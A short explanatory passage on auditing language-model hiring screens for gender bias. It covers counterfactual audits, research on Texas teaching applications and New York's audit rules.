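A counterfactual audit of each occupation avoids part of this difficulty, because it compares men and women with identical qualifications. According to Knowledge at Wharton, impact ratios in the research on Texas teaching applications were too imprecise to support strong conclusions, but the small gaps in the counterfactual audit persisted when the researchers changed the description of the school district or left out the interview transcripts. New York's rules do not require a counterfactual audit, but an employer could run one on past applications before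 using a language model to screen new ones.
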